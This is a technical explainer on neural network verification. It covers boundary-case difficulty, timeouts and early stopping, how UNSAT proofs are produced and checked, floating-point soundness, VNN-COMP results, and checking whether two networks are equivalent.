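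The relative standing of the tools also changed. Among the verifiers that run on ordinary processors, VeriNet had solved 15,800 queries about handwritten digits and Marabou 9,457. König also measured how much each tool adds to what the others can solve. When he counted only UNSAT answers, Marabou's contribution rose substantially and VeriNet's fell sharply. Marabou proved many properties that no other tool could, which the ranking by total answers had not shown.

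### Queries near the boundary

How close a query is to the boundary between SAT and UNSAT can affect solving time more than which side it is on. For example, the sum Y of ten copies of the small two-ReLU network has a true maximum of 20, but the first relaxation gives an upper bound of 30.

| Query | Answer | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Y ≥ 15.5 | SAT | about 2 starts of the attack |
| Y ≥ 19.5 | SAT | about 18 starts of the attack |
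| Y ≥ 20.5 | UNSAT | 59,049 leaves |
| Y ≥ 25.5 | UNSAT | 243 leaves |
| Y ≥ 29.5 | UNSAT | 3 leaves |
| Y ≥ 30.5 | UNSAT | the first bound |

At a random start, each copy has a one-in-four chance of being in its flat region, where it stays at 0. The attack raises the other copies to 2. To reach Y ≥ 19.5, all ten copies must start outside their flat regions, which happens in 5.6% of starts. For Y ≥ 15.5, up to two copies can be stuck, and 53% of starts succeed. An UNSAT proof for Y ≥ 25.5 has to lower the limits of five copies in every branch, which gives 3^5 = 243 branches.

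The work increases as the threshold approaches 20 from either side, but it increases far more on the UNSAT side, at least for plain branch and bound on this artificial network. However, proving that Y ≥ 30.5 is UNSAT takes a single bound calculation, which is less work than almost any attack.

Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. For Oval21, a set of queries about small colour photographs, the proposers use binary search to find a distance ε at which both an attack and simple bounds fail, so the query is neither easy to refute nor easy to prove. In tests by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN answered only 210 of 500 such queries within ten minutes each. The networks and images also differ from those in the handwritten-digit test, so the unanswered queries can't be attributed to ε alone.

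When a query is very close to the boundary, both SAT and UNSAT can be accepted as correct. In VNN-COMP 2026's adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 UNSAT answers and PyRAT for 17 SAT answers, and neither was penalized. The benchmark has 50 queries, so at least one was credited both ways, probably because the rules accept a counterexample whose output misses its condition by up to 0.0001.

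### Timeouts as missing data

A timeout doesn't show how much longer the answer would have taken, and leaving timeouts out makes a solver look faster than it is. For example, suppose ten UNSAT queries would need 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 20, 60, 200, 900 and 5,000 seconds, and the limit is 100 seconds. The seven that finish average 13 seconds, with a median of 2. For all ten, the true average is 619 seconds and the median is 12.5. No calculation can recover the true average from the seven finished runs. Counting the timeouts as "more than 100" still gives the correct median, because fewer than half of the runs timed out.

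That remedy does not work for comparing SAT with UNSAT, because we can't tell from the finished runs alone whether a query that timed out is SAT or UNSAT. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN found 33 counterexamples and 127 proofs and left 40 queries open. If all 40 are SAT, the tool answered fewer than half of the 73 SAT queries, so the median time for a SAT answer is above the time limit. If all 40 are UNSAT, the median for SAT could be a second or less.

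Timeouts also leave a classifier's robust accuracy uncertain. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and robustly at a given ε. The certified accuracy, which counts only the images with a proof, is a lower limit, and adding the timeouts gives an upper limit. Kaulen's 60,000 preliminary queries for Challenging Certified Training covered six networks with 10,000 images each, at 1,000 seconds per query.

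| Images and ε | Network | Correctly classified | Certified | Timeouts | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |
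| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% and 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% and 32.36% |

The standard network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy almost six percentage points higher than the wide one's, but their ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs. Because of the timeouts, we can't tell which network is more robust in any of the three pairs.

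The 2,994 timeouts made up 5% of the queries. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 35 days of machine time without producing an answer. Kaulen argues that better training is of limited practical value if the resulting guarantees take too much computation to establish.

The benchmark drawn from these queries is one of the hardest in the competition. With an average limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60 queries, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the leaders and possibly the same ones, but proved no queries UNSAT. Its lack of proofs is slightly surprising, because α,β-CROWN had answered 12 of the queries in less than ten seconds each in the preliminary runs, though perhaps most of those 12 were SAT.

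### What timeouts turn out to be

A stronger tool can answer some of the queries that time out in a weaker one. Comparing the results of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, with the winner's on five benchmarks shows what happened to the queries PyRAT left unanswered. The numbers are differences between totals and include any runs that ended in a crash or an "unknown".

| Benchmark | Left open by PyRAT | Extra proofs by α,β-CROWN | Extra counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Still open |
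|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81 | 39 | 2 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90 | 64 | 3 | 23 |
| Safe NLP | 33 | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 44 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 274 | 181 | 8 | 85 |

Of the 189 queries that the stronger tool settled, 96% were UNSAT. This fits the idea that attacks find most counterexamples early and that most of the slow queries left over are true properties.

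In the Oliva experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, most of the extra answers were presumably SAT. But those queries used an ε chosen to require splitting, which makes hidden counterexamples more likely. SoundnessBench is another exception, because α,β-CROWN's entire lead over PyRAT there comes from planted counterexamples. A timeout after a strong attack is therefore weak evidence for UNSAT on an ordinary query, and no evidence if someone selected or built the query to defeat attacks.

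Even the best tool has not solved the remaining 85 queries, so their mix of verdicts may not follow the same pattern either.

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN got no credit for 209 queries. Five image benchmarks (ViT, CIFAR-100, CORA, Tiny ImageNet and Challenging Certified Training) account for 190 of these. It answered every query on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so those benchmarks can no longer show whether a better tool exists.

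### Stopping hopeless runs early

Timeouts use most of the computing time in large verification experiments. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 7,519 queries from 11 benchmarks, with a limit of 600 seconds and one powerful graphics processor per run. It answered 5,785. If the other 1,734 all ran to the limit, they took about 289 of the total 326 hours. The 249 unanswered vision transformer queries would account for 99% of the time spent on that benchmark, where the average answered query took about five seconds.

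Kaulen and colleagues therefore tried to predict which runs would time out and stop them early. Every ten seconds, a classifier uses the state of the search to estimate whether the solver will finish in the remaining time. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold, the run stops and the result is "unknown". The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. They trained a separate one for each combination of solver, benchmark and ten-second checkpoint.

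The classifier uses some information available before any splitting, such as the initial bounds, how close the attack came to a counterexample and the number of unstable ReLUs. The rest describes the search so far, including the number of open cases, the depth of the tree and the current bound on the output. The size and progress of the tree were the most useful. The number of unstable ReLUs mattered little, although it determines the largest possible tree. The researchers suspect this is because no run comes close to exploring the full tree in ten minutes.

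With a confidence threshold of 0.99, the method cut running time by 64% on average over three solvers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval. It recognised 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have produced an answer after the first ten seconds. For α,β-CROWN, the total fell from 326 hours to 71, at a cost of 17 answers out of 5,785. A lower threshold saves more time and loses more answers, as the results for α,β-CROWN on 500 CIFAR-100 queries show:

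| Confidence threshold | Hours | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| no early stopping | 24.7 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 356 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 343 |

The method works poorly where it has few examples to learn from. On one benchmark, named after Marabou, the solvers answered most queries either very quickly or not at all, and each solver produced only 11 to 15 answers after the first ten seconds. VeriNet lost eight of these late answers, about half. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict a query's total running time after ten seconds, but the results varied too much between benchmarks to be useful.

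The savings do not include the time needed to produce training data, which requires running many queries to the full time limit. The researchers trained the classifiers on four fifths of each benchmark, tested them on the remaining fifth, and simulated the early stops on runs they had already completed. The method would save time overall for someone who verifies thousands of similar queries about one network, or who can reuse a classifier from an earlier network. Kaulen and colleagues did not test such reuse.

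Early stopping also widens the range for robust accuracy, since every stopped run counts as unknown. Of the CIFAR-100 queries, 27.8% had no answer after the full ten minutes, and early stopping with a threshold of 0.5 raises this to 31.4%. Early stopping loses only slow answers. If slow answers are mostly UNSAT, as the comparison between PyRAT and α,β-CROWN suggests, it removes more proofs than counterexamples and makes a network look less robust than a full run would.

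## How can an UNSAT answer be checked?

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network once on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer usually comes with nothing to check, so a user has to trust the solver's code, the libraries it calls and the rounding in its calculations. That trust was misplaced on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false UNSAT answers because of one bug in a library they share.

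An UNSAT answer can be checked if the solver writes a proof to go with it. A separate program, called a proof checker, then goes through the proof. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search for anything. Only a few solvers can write such proofs, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes efficient algorithms and tools as the field's main priority so far.

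### What a proof contains

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced Marabou's proofs. Each proof records the tree of cases the solver went through. At each fork, the branches have to cover both states of a ReLU, so that no input is left out. At each leaf, the solver supplies a list of multipliers, one per equation, to show that the constraints have no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints at a leaf have no solution.

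The tree for the query y ≥ 2.5 on the two-ReLU network has three leaves. In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, h1 = z1 and h2 = z2, which makes five equations in total. With a multiplier of 1 for each, they add up like this:

```
x1 + x2 − z1 = 0     (×1)
x1 − x2 − z2 = 0     (×1)
z1 − h1      = 0     (×1)
z2 − h2      = 0     (×1)
h1 + h2 − y  = 0     (×1)
-------------------------
2·x1 − y     = 0
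```

But x1 is at most 1 and the query requires y to be at least 2.5, so 2·x1 − y is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0. The leaf therefore contains no counterexample. The proof only has to store the five multipliers, since the checker can do the addition and look up the bounds itself. The checker never has to divide, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If a rounding error had turned the last one into 0.9, the sum would be 2·x1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2 − 0.9·y. Since h1 and h2 are never negative, this is at most 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, and the proof still works. With 0.8, the upper bound would be 0 and the checker would reject the leaf. So a solver can search with fast, imprecise arithmetic as long as the checker adds carefully. Queries near the boundary leave less room for error. For y ≥ 2.0001, the last multiplier would have to be above 0.99995 if the others stayed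 at 1.

Some leaves need an intermediate result, which the proof has to establish first. If the first ReLU is inactive, h1 is 0 and h1 + h2 − y is at most 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. This bound relies on h2 ≤ 2, which is not one of the query's constraints, so the proof derives it as a lemma. Since x1 − x2 is at most 2, z2 is at most 2, and a ReLU with an input of at most 2 outputs at most 2.

A proof grows with its number of leaves. An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations, so a proof with a million leaves could contain 305 million multipliers. At eight bytes each, they would take up about 2.4 gigabytes, not counting the lemmas.

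### Can the checker be trusted?

When a solver supplies a proof, users have to trust the checker instead of the solver. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program, and its developers doubted its floating-point precision and the correctness of its code. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved that the new checker is correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

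This was the only formally verified checker for neural network proofs that Isac and colleagues knew of. It does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only with small networks.

Isac and colleagues took a different route with Picid, their clause-learning version of Marabou. It writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several existing checkers can read. A propositional logic solver handles the case splitting, so clauses replace the tree. For the small network, the three leaves would give these clauses:

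- The first ReLU is active.
- At least one of the two ReLUs is inactive.
- The first ReLU is inactive or the second is active.

The logical part of the proof shows that no combination of states satisfies all three clauses, and the multipliers show that each clause is correct. If Marabou can't produce valid multipliers for a case, Picid marks the gap as a "hole" in the proof, which a more precise tool can examine later.

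### How well do Picid's proofs hold up?

Isac and colleagues checked the proofs with Carcara, an independent program that calculates with as many digits as it needs. Carcara itself is not formally verified. The table shows Picid's results on one processor core. The average times cover only queries that all the tested versions solved.

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes | Invalid proofs | Solving, seconds | Checking, seconds |
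|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 256 | 173 |
| Cersyve | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| Safe NLP | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 50 |
| MNIST | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 9 |

Isac and colleagues write that over 99.9% of the proofs were valid, but these counts give 510 out of 514, or 99.2%. The other 54 UNSAT answers have no check result, so only about 90% of all UNSAT answers have a proof that was confirmed valid. Some of the missing checks presumably ran out of time or memory. Picid also writes no proof when it settles a query during preprocessing, so a bug there might go unnoticed.

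Proofs are most clearly useful when a solver fails. On one query from Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, Marabou returned SAT while Picid wrongly returned UNSAT. Picid's proof had gaps in the cases where the error could have occurred, and without the proof, a Picid user would have had no warning.

Checking took less time than solving on three benchmarks, but 2.6 times as long as solving on Safe NLP. Running Picid on 16 cores sped up solving but slowed down proof checking, probably because the parallel workers prove similar things separately. On ACAS Xu, the average solving time fell from 256 to 147 seconds, while the checking time rose from 173 to 329 seconds. The total time increased on all four benchmarks, so parallel solving didn't help someone who wants a checked answer.

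The main drawback of requiring a proof today is having to use a slower solver. On Safe NLP, Picid gave 249 UNSAT answers with 30 minutes per query. α,β-CROWN gave 418 in the competition with a limit of 20 seconds, though it had a graphics card and Picid had one processor core. The largest networks in Picid's tests had 1,024 ReLUs, while α,β-CROWN has proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. The 212 UNSAT answers on MNIST are enough to prove at most 23 images robust, because Picid can't yet handle a condition of the form "any of the nine wrong classes wins". Isac and colleagues therefore split each property into nine queries, and an image counts as robust only if all nine are UNSAT.

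General-purpose SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas containing arithmetic, are not an alternative. One of them, cvc5, can also write Alethe proofs, but it failed to solve a single ACAS Xu query in two hours.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer presented another kind of proof, for NeuralSAT, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Isac and colleagues explain that these proofs contain less detail, so the checker must repeatedly call a MILP solver to fill in the steps. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid, but technical problems kept them from testing it. Most MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances, so this kind of check probably gives weaker assurance than adding up multipliers exactly.

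### Rounding in the deployed network

A checked proof protects against rounding errors in the solver, but the deployed network makes rounding errors too. Networks often run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so 1 + 10^8 rounds to 10^8. A program that computes 1 + 10^8 − 10^8 from left to right gets 0, but one that starts with the two large numbers gets 1.

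Suppose we add the term 0.6·(1 − s) to the output of the small network. In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so y still never exceeds 2. The query y ≥ 2.5 is therefore UNSAT, and even the strictest checker would accept the proof. Yet a program that adds from left to right outputs 2.6 at the input (1, 0). The same network file could be safe on one machine and unsafe on another because the machines add in a different order. This example is artificial, but it illustrates how a verifier that is sound for the real-valued network can be unsound for the deployed one, as Szász and colleagues proved.

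In ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a safety margin can cover them. If a solver proves that the output y stays below 2.4, and rounding is shown never to change it by more than 0.1, the deployed output stays below 2.5. The proof for the real-valued network doesn't establish the rounding bound, which depends on the hardware and software that will run the network.

Some tools deal with rounding directly. PyRAT's team claims "floating-point soundness on CPU", though the tool also uses graphics processors for large networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes verifying the program that computes the network, including its floating-point operations, arguing that existing neural network verifiers can't rule out faults in that program. It introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in plain C, and uses it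 to test eight general software verifiers. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, which is still small compared with the image classifiers in VNN-COMP.

### How VNN-COMP treats the two answers

Rounding also affects counterexamples, so VNN-COMP 2026 requires exact inputs but tolerates a tiny error in the output. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance cannot refute another tool's UNSAT answer. The organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. Ladner and colleagues point out that this makes the result reproducible but still dependent on the software. A counterexample very close to the boundary might fail in another program.

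UNSAT answers get no comparable check. An UNSAT answer earns full points unless some tool submits a valid counterexample.

SobolBox bases its UNSAT answers on sampling rather than proof, yet it got credit for 204 of them in the regular track, including 115 on ACAS Xu and all 59 on Linearize NN, and received only two penalties. Most of the 204 answers are probably correct, since other tools proved the same number or more on nearly every benchmark. The exception is cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, where SobolBox got credit for nine UNSAT answers and no other tool got credit for more than eight.

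### The vision transformer benchmark

ACT's result on the vision transformer benchmark raises a similar question on a larger scale. ACT was credited with 200 UNSAT answers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. Because of this gap, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, received only 61.5 of the 100 available points.

The competition could not check the 77 answers that separate ACT from α,β-CROWN, because the benchmark's proposers had removed every query on which their attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark therefore "may not be able to reflect soundness issues in verifiers". None of the competing tools produced a counterexample, so an UNSAT answer could not lose points.

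ACT's result is plausible for several reasons. Vision transformers contain operations such as softmax, which α,β-CROWN has to relax, and another method could well get tighter bounds. ACT also runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds. This check can expose unsound bounds but can't rule them out. ACT also doesn't report UNSAT indiscriminately. On SAT ReLU, where half the queries are UNSAT, it got credit for only one UNSAT answer and received no penalties.

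ACT's other results are a reason for caution. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and 139 on Safe NLP, compared with 418. It also received ten penalties in the regular track, though not necessarily for wrong answers. A tool can do worse than others on most benchmarks and still do best on one, so these results don't show that any of the 200 answers are wrong. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, and the 2026 version has no transformers. Vision transformers with planted counterexamples would be a much better test, and Zhou and colleagues included some in their original benchmark.

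### What a clean record is worth

Vibecheck, the runner-up, has no recorded incorrect result. Its answers in the regular track were 1,161 counterexamples and 1,947 proofs. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they built it largely by giving instructions to an AI model. They used the AI coding assistant Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

The organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it, but the proofs are harder to check. A false UNSAT answer can be detected only if another tool finds a counterexample that Vibecheck missed. α,β-CROWN found at least 22 such counterexamples: 14 on traffic signs, six on SoundnessBench and two on MalBeWare. Vibecheck had left all of those queries open, so none of them revealed a false UNSAT answer, but 22 queries are a small test for 1,947 proofs. The counterexamples that Vibecheck found itself are little evidence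 that its proof code is correct, because that code may never have run on those queries.

Other evidence supports Vibecheck's UNSAT answers. All 50 that it gave on SAT ReLU match the answers the benchmark's author knew in advance. On Safe NLP, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN answered every query and agreed on all 418 proofs. This agreement would be weaker evidence if the two tools shared code or made the same mistake in a formula, and Vibecheck does use a version of α-CROWN's slope tuning. A clean record also isn't unusual, since PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no recorded errors in the regular track either.

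The record makes frequent, obvious errors in Vibecheck unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the tool is sound. The records of hand-written tools don't establish that either. If Vibecheck produced proofs, an independent checker could test each UNSAT answer, and it would matter much less how the solver's code was written. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Picid's results suggest that such proofs are already feasible for some small ReLU networks, but they are still far from feasible for most of the image benchmarks.

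## How is the equivalence of two networks put to a solver?

Every query so far has concerned one network, but developers often replace a network with another that should do the same job. Pruning deletes weights, quantisation stores them with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Developers also retrain networks, for instance to make them more robust. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) point out that most compression methods come with test results but no proof that the new network behaves like the old one.

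An equivalence proof can also show that a large network has a property already proved for a small one. If the small network's output stays at least 0.1 below a limit and the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.1, the large network's output never exceeds the limit.

### Three definitions

Let f and g be two networks with the same inputs and outputs, and X the set of allowed inputs. The usual definitions are

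```
exact equality       f(x) = g(x)                  for every x in X
ε-equivalence        ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε            for every x in X
top-1 equivalence    argmax f(x) = argmax g(x)    for every x in X
```

Here argmax is the class with the highest score, and ‖ ‖ is usually the largest difference in any single output. (Some papers require the difference to be strictly below ε, which matters only for queries exactly on the boundary.)

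Exact equality is rarely useful, because changing one weight usually changes some output slightly, but it holds for the rewritten networks in the ReluSplitter benchmark.

Neither ε-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other. With ε = 0.1, two inputs are enough to show this:

| Scores from f | Scores from g | Largest difference | Within ε? | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 | yes | no |
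| (3, 1) | (9, 2) | 6 | no | yes |

If the top class in f leads every other class by more than 2ε, then ε-equivalence guarantees that g picks the same class, because each score differs between the two networks by at most ε. If the lead is smaller, g may pick a different class.

A sensible ε depends on the scale of the outputs. Teuber and colleagues used 0.05 for ACAS Xu networks and 15 for an image classifier. Errors also add up over several replacements. If a pruned network is within 0.1 of the original and its quantised version is within 0.1 of the pruned one, the quantised version is only guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the original. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) note in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* that approximate equivalence is therefore not an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, whereas top-1 equivalence is. They also define a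 stricter version of top-1 equivalence, in which the k highest-scoring classes must come in the same order.

### Two networks in one query

The two-ReLU network can serve as f, with a smaller network g(x) = 2·ReLU(x1) as its replacement. The query contains the constraints of both networks, which share their inputs, and a condition that the outputs disagree. For ε = 0.5 it is

```
shared inputs    −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1      −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
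network f        z1 = x1 + x2     z2 = x1 − x2
                 h1 = ReLU(z1)    h2 = ReLU(z2)
                 y  = h1 + h2
network g        z3 = x1          h3 = ReLU(z3)
                 v  = 2·h3
disagreement     y − v > 0.5  or  v − y > 0.5
```

If the solver returns SAT, it gives an input on which the networks' outputs differ by more than ε. An UNSAT result proves that the networks are ε-equivalent. Here the answer is SAT, because the input (0, 1) gives y = 1 and v = 0. The outputs never differ by more than 1, so the query is UNSAT for any ε of 1 or more.

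The networks also disagree when used as classifiers that label an input "high" if the output is at least 1.5. At (0.6, 1), f gives 1.6 and g gives 1.2, so only f labels the input "high".

If the networks have n inputs, m outputs each, and N and N′ ReLUs, the query has

- n + 2(N + N′) + 2m variables,
- N + N′ + 2m equations,
- N + N′ ReLU constraints.

The query for two ACAS Xu networks, each with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, has 1,215 variables, 610 equations and 600 ReLU constraints before the disagreement condition is added. This is almost twice the size of a query about one network, but the maximum number of activation patterns is squared, from about 2 × 10^90 to about 4 × 10^180.

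The disagreement condition adds more cases. For ε-equivalence with m outputs, at least one of 2m inequalities must hold (10 for ACAS Xu). For top-1 equivalence, Eleftheriadis and colleagues list every pair of different classes that f and g could choose. Ten classes give 90 pairs, each with 18 inequalities. Teuber and colleagues instead take one class at a time, restrict the inputs to those where f chooses it, and calculate how far any other class's score can exceed that class's score in g.

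### Is equivalence harder in theory?

Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete, so proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Both problems are in the same complexity classes as their single-network counterparts.

Checking equivalence is at least as hard as verifying a single network, because an equivalence checker can answer any query y ≥ c about a network with output y by comparing two networks. The first extends the original network to output ReLU(y − c + ε), and the second always outputs 0. Their outputs differ by at least ε exactly when y ≥ c. The published proof uses a different construction that also covers several constraints at once.

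Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved the same result for top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. The earlier argument did not carry over directly because they needed a version of the starting problem with only strict inequalities, and they first had to show that this version is NP-complete too.

### Why an exact copy is hard to verify

A solver that relaxes each ReLU separately can't immediately establish that a network is equivalent to an exact copy of itself, although this is obvious to a person.

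Suppose g is a copy of the two-ReLU network. At the origin, all four ReLUs receive 0, and their bounds are −2 and 2. The triangle relaxation allows each of them to output anything between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs of f can therefore output 1 while both ReLUs of g output 0, which makes the network outputs 2 and 0. The relaxation thus allows a difference of 2, although the true difference is 0. Knowing only that each network's output lies between 0 and 2 would give the same limit on the difference.

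The relaxation loses the fact that the two copies of a ReLU always have the same input and so the same output. The solver has to split to recover it. If it makes the first ReLU of f active, then z1 ≥ 0, and the same ReLU in g must be active too. A linear programming solver can derive this, but a tool that doesn't recompute the bounds of hidden neurons after a split may not, and may then split on the ReLU in g as well. Only four of the 16 activation patterns of the four ReLUs occur away from the boundaries between regions.

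In deeper networks, the errors build up from layer to layer in each network separately. *Revisiting Differential Verification* gives this as the reason early work found it inefficient to join two networks into one and use an ordinary verifier.

Near-copies cause a further problem. If a weight in g is 1.01 instead of 1, so that its first ReLU receives 1.01·x1 + x2, the twins switch on at slightly different places. In the wedge between those places, which is nowhere wider than 0.01, one twin is active and the other isn't. The solver has to treat this wedge as a separate case. Teuber and colleagues found that such tiny regions can make linear programming solvers unreliable. In one case, a solver gave very different maximum values for the same problem, depending on the queries it had received before. Their tool therefore uses an exact solver to confirm that a case is empty before discarding it.

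### Experiments with an SMT solver

Eleftheriadis and colleagues describe their work as a first SMT encoding of the problem. The one earlier SAT/SMT approach they name applied only to binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They ran Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, on a laptop with 12 GB of memory and set a ten-minute limit for queries about two different networks.

The smallest networks take ten bits as input and learn to detect whether the input contains three or more 1s in a row. Each pair has a network with one hidden layer and a network with two. The table gives Z3's answers and the time in seconds. The total difference column shows the sum of the differences in both outputs.

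| Hidden neurons in both networks | Variables | Exact equality | Total difference, ε = 5 | Largest difference, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 438 | SAT, 0.04 | UNSAT, 35 | UNSAT, 48 | SAT, 0.23 |
| 40 | 958 | SAT, 0.08 | SAT, 0.20 | UNSAT, 157 | SAT, 0.4 |
| 65 | 1,644 | SAT, 0.12 | UNSAT, 385 | UNSAT, 531 | UNSAT, 182 |
| 90 | 2,538 | SAT, 0.19 | SAT, 245 | timeout | SAT, 86 |
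| 160 | 4,998 | SAT, 0.35 | timeout | out of memory, 509 | SAT, 240 |
| 230 | 7,858 | SAT, 0.5 | timeout | out of memory, 568 | SAT, 450 |
| 300 | 11,118 | SAT, 0.75 | timeout | out of memory, 588 | timeout |
| 420 | 15,978 | SAT, 1.13 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The column for exact equality is not very informative, because almost any input shows that two separately trained networks aren't identical. The pair with 40 hidden neurons gives the clearest comparison of SAT and UNSAT times. For the same two networks, Z3 took 0.2 seconds to find an input where the total difference reaches 5, and 157 seconds to prove that no single output differs by 10. For the three smallest pairs, every SAT answer took less than half a second and every UNSAT answer took at least 35 seconds. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call the gap remarkable.

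These problems are very small. If only inputs of zeros and ones matter, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and running both networks on each one would show almost instantly whether the networks in any row of the table are equivalent.

The researchers also compared classifiers of handwritten digits:

| Hidden neurons in both networks | Variables | Exact equality | Total difference, ε = 5 | Largest difference, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
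|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32,644 | SAT, 2.1 | SAT, 44 | SAT, 42 | SAT, 41 |
| 90 | 97,484 | SAT, 6.2 | SAT, 16 | SAT, 17 | SAT, 17 |
| 150 | 163,924 | SAT, 10.3 | SAT, 28 | SAT, 28 | out of memory, 230 |
| 300 | 337,024 | SAT, 21 | SAT, 56 | SAT, 57 | SAT, 54 |
| 600 | 713,224 | SAT, 45 | SAT, 120 | SAT, 120 | SAT, 118 |

Z3 solved queries with 713,224 variables in two minutes, although it had timed out on a bit-vector query with 2,538, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty here. That number also depends heavily on the encoding, which uses roughly two variables for every weight. For the smallest pair of digit classifiers, the formula given earlier yields 864 variables, while this encoding uses 32,644.

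The digit queries were probably all SAT because the input set apparently includes every possible 28-by-28 image. Most of those images look like noise, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained classifiers to agree on noise, so an UNSAT result was unlikely.

In a third case, the networks imitate a controller that keeps a car in its lane. The researchers compared versions of the same network after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. The query for each pair has 17,920 variables. Z3 showed within two seconds that no two versions are identical, but for ε = 0.5 it timed out on all three pairs. The output is a steering angle, and 0.5 corresponds to about 29 degrees, so Z3 couldn't rule out that five more rounds of training change the steering by that much on some input.

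### One changed weight

To check their encoding, Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared networks with exact copies of themselves. Z3 returned UNSAT every time, even for a query with 22 million variables, which took about 25 minutes. Z3 probably detected that the two sets of constraints were identical and simplified the problem before searching, because the time grew almost in proportion to the number of variables, and the time for a real search through cases would normally grow much faster. The results therefore probably don't contradict the argument that exact copies are hard.

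The researchers then took a digit classifier with 7,960 weights and constants and changed a few at random:

| Weights changed | Total difference, ε = 5 | Largest difference, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | UNSAT, 2.5 s | UNSAT, 2.6 s | UNSAT, 2.7 s |
| 1 | UNSAT, 30 s | UNSAT, 30 s | timeout |
| 2 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

If two networks differ in only one weight, a short calculation can bound the difference between their scores. Suppose the weight connects a pixel to a hidden neuron and changes by 0.1. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the neuron's input changes by at most 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron's output also changes by at most 0.1, and each score changes by at most 0.1 times the absolute value of the weight connecting the neuron to that score. Differential verification is based on this idea, but an encoding that treats the networks as two separate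 sets of constraints does not use it.

### Mixed-integer programming and path enumeration

Kleine Büning and colleagues had already proposed a MILP-based method in 2020, which Teuber and colleagues call MILPEquiv. According to Teuber and colleagues, it encodes both networks and the equivalence property as one optimisation problem, and the networks may have different structures. An optimiser can find the largest difference directly instead of testing one value of ε. For the two-ReLU network and its smaller replacement, it would return 1, which is enough to decide whether they are equivalent for any ε. MILPEquiv can also find the largest distance around a given input within which two networks remain equivalent. It worked well on small examples, such as two digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLUs in total.

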